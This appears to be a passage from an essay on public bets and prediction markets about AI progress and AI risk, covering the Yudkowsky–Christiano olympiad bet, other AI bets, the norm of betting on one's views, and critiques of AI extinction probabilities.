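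Cowen disagreed on the same blog. He compared small personal bets to supporting a sports team and thought people reveal more about their beliefs through how they spend their time and money. Tabarrok answered that small stakes do change what people say. The reciprocal scoring experiment gives him some support, since recruits rewarded for accuracy made better forecasts than those who weren't. But the recruits answered a researcher's questions in private, and a public figure with an audience to please may behave differently.

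### Four bets on AI progress

People who disagree about AI have made several public bets. In each of these four, one side expected faster progress than the other.

| Expected faster progress | Expected slower progress | Terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | An AI built before the contest wins gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said above 16%, Christiano below 8%. No money. | Gold in July 2025 |
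| Scott Alexander | Vitor, a reader of his blog | By June 2025, an AI draws at least three of five described scenes correctly, with ten tries at each. $100. | Alexander won |
| Two people who accepted an open offer | Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | At least two of seven AI milestones happen before 2026. Even odds. | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage stakes $20,000 against $2,000. | Open |

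The side that expected faster progress won all three settled bets. Three cases are too few to show that sceptics are usually wrong, and *2025 in AI predictions* lists failed predictions by people who expected fast progress. For example, the programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI testably, as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The prospect of a large loss made his claim precise, but it was still false.

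Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only credibility on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano said in advance how much the result should count. Yudkowsky gave an AI win a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, that person should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% against 84%). Christiano later added that a smaller change would also be reasonable, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

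He also said that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. Few forecasters say beforehand how a result would change their views, and doing so left him less room to dismiss the result afterwards.

The wording still caused trouble. Yudkowsky had once referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the 2025 olympiad. Traders on Manifold argued over whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano ruled that only the 2025 olympiad would count. He also wrote a long list of rules on time limits, repeated attempts and partial credit.

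Christiano accepted that he had lost. But *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* points out that he had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, which he gave a chance of less than 4%, and neither company's model solved it. Before the contest, he had given three reasons on Manifold why his forecast might be too low. He thought he had overestimated how hard olympiad problems were, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the prediction he disagreed with most. Only the third reason was about AI, which had progressed faster in mathematics than Christiano expected.

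By late 2026 Christiano reportedly thought AI systems could take over within a year. This was a far bigger change in his views than he had promised, and four years of AI progress probably caused more of it than the bet did.

Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* recounts a bet offered by Vitor, who had written that truly solving AI models' trouble with combining parts correctly seemed to require human-level intelligence. One of the test pictures for the bet was a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth.

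The bet's written terms first restrained Alexander, the eventual winner. In September 2022, after three months, he announced that he had won, based on some pictures from a Google model. He withdrew the claim after readers objected and a team of professional image raters agreed with them. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the official judge, the writer Gwern, ruled in his favour at the end of the three years. Without written terms, Alexander could easily have gone on believing that he had won in 2022.

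According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Vitor conceded but complained about the early announcement and small changes Alexander had made to the terms. Marcus, who was not part of the bet, accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won on the specifics, but disputed that AI had mastered the skill. Marcus has a point, because five pictures are a small sample of what Vitor's original claim covered. But Vitor had agreed to them as a fair test, which makes it harder for him to say they prove nothing.

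Barnett and Besiroglu wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a post that gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, an estimate they thought greatly overstated. The seven milestones in their bet, listed in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, included high scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, an olympiad gold medal, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away.

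Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years early, and Besiroglu followed in December. This is the clearest case of a bettor changing his mind. Barnett wrote that he had predicted too late a date for AI's arrival and hadn't looked carefully at the milestones. Extending past trends would have shown that he was likely to lose. So the bet made him more careful, but only after he had made it. The bet also left the original dispute open, because an AI can pass two tests without being extremely dangerous.

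Other people have kept their views after losing a bet. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich backed his warnings about scarce resources in a bet with the economist Julian Simon and lost. Hanson (1995), in *Could Gambling Save Science?*, reports that Ehrlich kept making the same predictions and refused to bet again. Newspapers challenged Simon to bet on something more meaningful, then declined to print his letters accepting.

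The open bet grew out of lists of tasks that Marcus had proposed for bets in 2023 and 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage dropped physical tasks such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen. The ten remaining tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

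At these odds, Brundage would expect to gain only if he thinks AI has more than a 20 / 22 = 91% chance of passing. Marcus would expect to gain if he thinks the chance is below 91%, and both men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

Both men have promised to donate their full stakes whatever happens, and the winner only chooses which charity gets the loser's money. Losing the bet therefore won't cost either of them any extra money. They risk their reputations instead, as in the olympiad bet.

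### What does it show if someone refuses to bet?

Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2017) thinks readers should ignore commentators who won't bet. He compares them to self-declared tennis champions who have never played in public. He argues that nobody has time to listen to everyone, so people need a quick way to find those with good judgement.

But a refusal can have many causes besides doubt. One is wealth. Suppose somebody proposes an even bet of $1,000 to people with different savings. If they value money on the logarithmic scale of the Kelly rule, they should accept only when they are at least this confident:

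| Savings | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | 63% |
| $10,000 | 52.5% |
| $1,000,000 | Just over 50% |

A student who is 60% sure of winning should turn down a large bet that a millionaire would accept when only 51% sure. Smaller stakes solve this problem, but then bettors care about the result mostly out of pride.

Reputation matters more for well-known people. An expert who is 80% sure of a claim would gain $60 on average from an even $100 bet. If losing in public would hurt her as much as losing another $1,000, and winning would bring her no extra respect, the average becomes 60 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −$140. An unknown challenger has much less to lose and may enjoy the attention either way. Famous people also receive many more challenges than they could answer, as Dourado says in defence of Cowen in *Some points on betting*. Their challengers will usually pick the claims that look weakest,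 as Christiano thought Yudkowsky had done.

A careful person may also refuse to bet because she doesn't expect the other side to pay, or because she fears an argument over the wording like the ones above.

Accepting a bet can also mislead people about what the bettor believes. The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, notes that people may bet to offset a risk they already face. He once made two bets with different people, arranged so that he couldn't lose, and neither revealed what he believed.

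Cowen worries that if scholars had to bet on their views, they would stop sharing half-formed ideas. Caplan replies, in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that the norm burdens people who think out loud and then won't back down when others offer good criticism. This is a reasonable distinction. A researcher who says that AI might escape human control, and explains how, doesn't need to bet on it. If she says that it will almost certainly happen by 2030, it is fair to ask her for a probability and for some earlier event that would change her mind. A written forecast would work nearly as well as a bet, and she could give one however little money she had.

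### Do winners gain influence?

Caplan (Econlib, 2016) accepts that losing one bet doesn't prove a theory wrong, but he calls it a firm reason to have less confidence in the theory and in the person who held it. A reputation should therefore depend on many bets. If 100 commentators each choose sides in five even bets by tossing a coin, about 19 will win at least four. Nobody in the AI debate seems to have enough settled public bets to rule out luck.

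Even a long record may not help. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather, who bet with a bookmaker at the official forecasters' odds. Over six months he won 80% of about 150 bets and nearly doubled the money he staked, but the official forecasters refused to take him seriously or bet with him.

A good betting record in one subject may also be weak evidence of good judgment in another. Caplan had a perfect record when he made his end-of-the-world bet with Yudkowsky. He also has a bet with Barnett on whether an AI can pass his exams by 2029, but Manifold's users have put his chance of winning that one at 7%.

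### Does anyone use the prices?

Hanson imagined newspapers printing the odds on scientific disputes the way they print share prices. This has partly happened, as the Asterisk essay mentions Reuters, Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal reports that cite market odds on wars and tariffs. The essay reports 2,821 markets on risks such as military strikes and bank failures, with median trading of $82,000 per market, and describes them as useful, especially to energy traders and shipping companies.

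The essay found only 184 markets on whether political and business leaders' claims were credible, with $173 million in trading. Two thirds of that trading was on the Epstein files, and most of the other markets were about Donald Trump, which leaves very little for the promises and warnings of AI executives.

When a market exists, it can provide this kind of check. In May 2025, with US tariffs on China set at well over 100%, Polymarket opened a contract on whether the two countries would reach an agreement within 90 days. The price stayed around 60 to 80 cents through the summer, and the countries reached an agreement shortly before the deadline. A company that had planned for the full tariffs could have learned from this price that the tariffs would probably not last.

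But accuracy doesn't seem to be enough to attract users. Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, and the essay's author, who used to work there, says they have had little effect on institutions. He also considers the current AI contracts too poor to guide decisions. He now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that markets fall short. His evidence is mostly that he hasn't seen people use the prices, and a bank or ministry that used them privately would be hard to spot. But private use wouldn't make claims about AI more careful, because that happens only if speakers expect their audience to know the price.

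### Guesses that look like measurements

People may also take a price too seriously. The Asterisk essay calls the betting on the Epstein files "prediction laundering", a term from a 2026 paper by Rohanifar and colleagues. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same metaphor to forecasts of AI catastrophe. They argue that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

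They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar cases.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the number of small ones. No comparable theory covers AI.
- **The forecaster's own judgement.** Forecasters may ask for trust based on their record, but their judgements about AI differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more.

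They also argue that nobody can check whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two people who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably who was better.

That number is so large because they assume the two people answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, their luck on ordinary events is identical and cancels out. About 80,000 questions are then enough, and only about 800 of them need to be on events with a chance below 1%. A simpler check needs only about 300 questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, she is probably exaggerating, because if she were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

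Researchers can test whether people exaggerate rare risks in general. The lack of similar cases is the stronger objection, because a good record of forecasting bank failures and earthquakes may be no guide to accuracy about AI. The tournament supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, since forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

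### Does a market price avoid the objection?

A price on extinction would have the same weakness, because traders have no similar cases or theory to work from either. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) argues that only an experiment can give real information about a scientific hypothesis. Most traders won't have run one, so they add only their opinions.

Hanson answers that a market can pay for the experiment. In his invented example, traders see a 4% chance that a particle called the neutrino is heavier than a certain value. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a measurement that lowers the chance to at most 0.1%. It buys No contracts until the Yes price falls to 2.5 cents, publishes its result, and starts selling them when the Yes price reaches 0.7 cents, for a gain of $400,000.

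This requires an enormous market. The laboratory pays about 96.75 cents for each No contract and sells it for 99.3, so it needs:

$400,000 / $0.0255 = 15.7 million contracts

They would cost about $15 million, nearly 200 times the total trading in Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement by June 2026. No current market on advanced AI could therefore fund serious research in this way. There is also no experiment that could settle whether AI will kill everyone.

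A forecaster can publish her reasoning for others to criticize, but a market price comes without any, so in this respect it is worse than a written forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that limits people's freedom, for example by banning open AI models, owes them a reason they could accept. An official who relied on a price could say only that some unknown people had been willing to pay that much.

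They do see a role for forecasts of AI test scores and economic effects, because people can build a track record on those. Most AI contracts cover such events, so the objection applies fully to prices on catastrophe but much less to prices on next year's models.

### Decisions still need some probability

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that giving a probability to a one-off event is fine in principle, but they object to basing policy on estimates this unreliable. They also think that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

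A government that does nothing is also acting on a belief about the risk, even if it never states a number. Suppose it counts human extinction as a loss of $500 trillion, which many people would consider far too low. A policy is worth its cost if the risk is greater than the cost divided by the loss it would prevent:

| Invented policy | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth it if the risk is above |
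|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter testing of new models | $20 billion | 10% | 0.04% |
| A long halt to AI development | $2 trillion | 50% | 0.8% |

Testing is worth its cost at both medians from the tournament, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, so a government could adopt it without deciding which group to believe. The halt is worth its cost only at the experts' median. People most want a reliable probability for decisions like the halt, and neither markets nor forecasters can supply one.

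Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Testing might qualify, since it also finds ordinary faults. But their rule excludes any policy that makes sense only if the risk is substantial, which favours people who think the risk is small. The table is also weak, because its shares of risk removed are guesses too. Another reader pointed out that a government cannot work out from a single probability of doom how much any policy would change that probability.

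### Who gains from a demand to bet?

Sceptics of AI risk, including Caplan and Cowen, often challenge worried people to bet, but bets can also test confident reassurance. In all three settled bets, the losers had given low odds to something AI would soon do, and the results showed everyone that they had been too confident.

It is harder to test someone who denies that a disaster will happen. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of an AI accident that kills 1,000 people at 5%, and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Even if the first person is right, there is a 60% chance that no such accident happens in ten years. The sceptic would then have won all ten yearly bets and would look like the much better forecaster.

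Christiano's way of scoring is fairer than counting wins, which reassures people too easily. The sceptic gave each quiet year a probability of 0.999 and the person who warned of an accident gave it 0.95, so ten quiet years should raise people's trust in the sceptic relative to the other person by a factor of about 1.65. A single accident would favour the person who gave the warning by 50 to 1.

Bets also work best on events that are soon, narrowly defined, and survivable, so that both sides can settle. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for other disagreements to bet on and found none that would clearly settle "before the end of days". One candidate was whether the world economy would double within four years at some point before AI ended the world. Yudkowsky doubted it, but he could win only once the end was too close for four more years of growth.

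They settled on school mathematics, which neither of them considered central to the danger. Someone who expects AI to cause visible trouble first can make many bets on that trouble and build a reputation, but someone who expects a sudden catastrophe can't, however good her reasons are. Someone who makes the reassuring claim that AGI is decades away can lose a bet next year but must wait decades to win one.

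Bettors can avoid the wait by betting on what informed people will think. In 2024 Scott Alexander bet that two years of new evidence would not persuade superforecasters that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He won $250,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*. Two people who disagree about AI could similarly bet on whether superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction will be above 1% in 2030. The result would show whose arguments careful readers had found more convincing, but not who was right about extinction. Alexander kept the terms of his bet secret for the two years because he feared that publicity would bias the result. The bet gave him a strong reason to be careful, but nobody else could compare it with what he was writing at the time.
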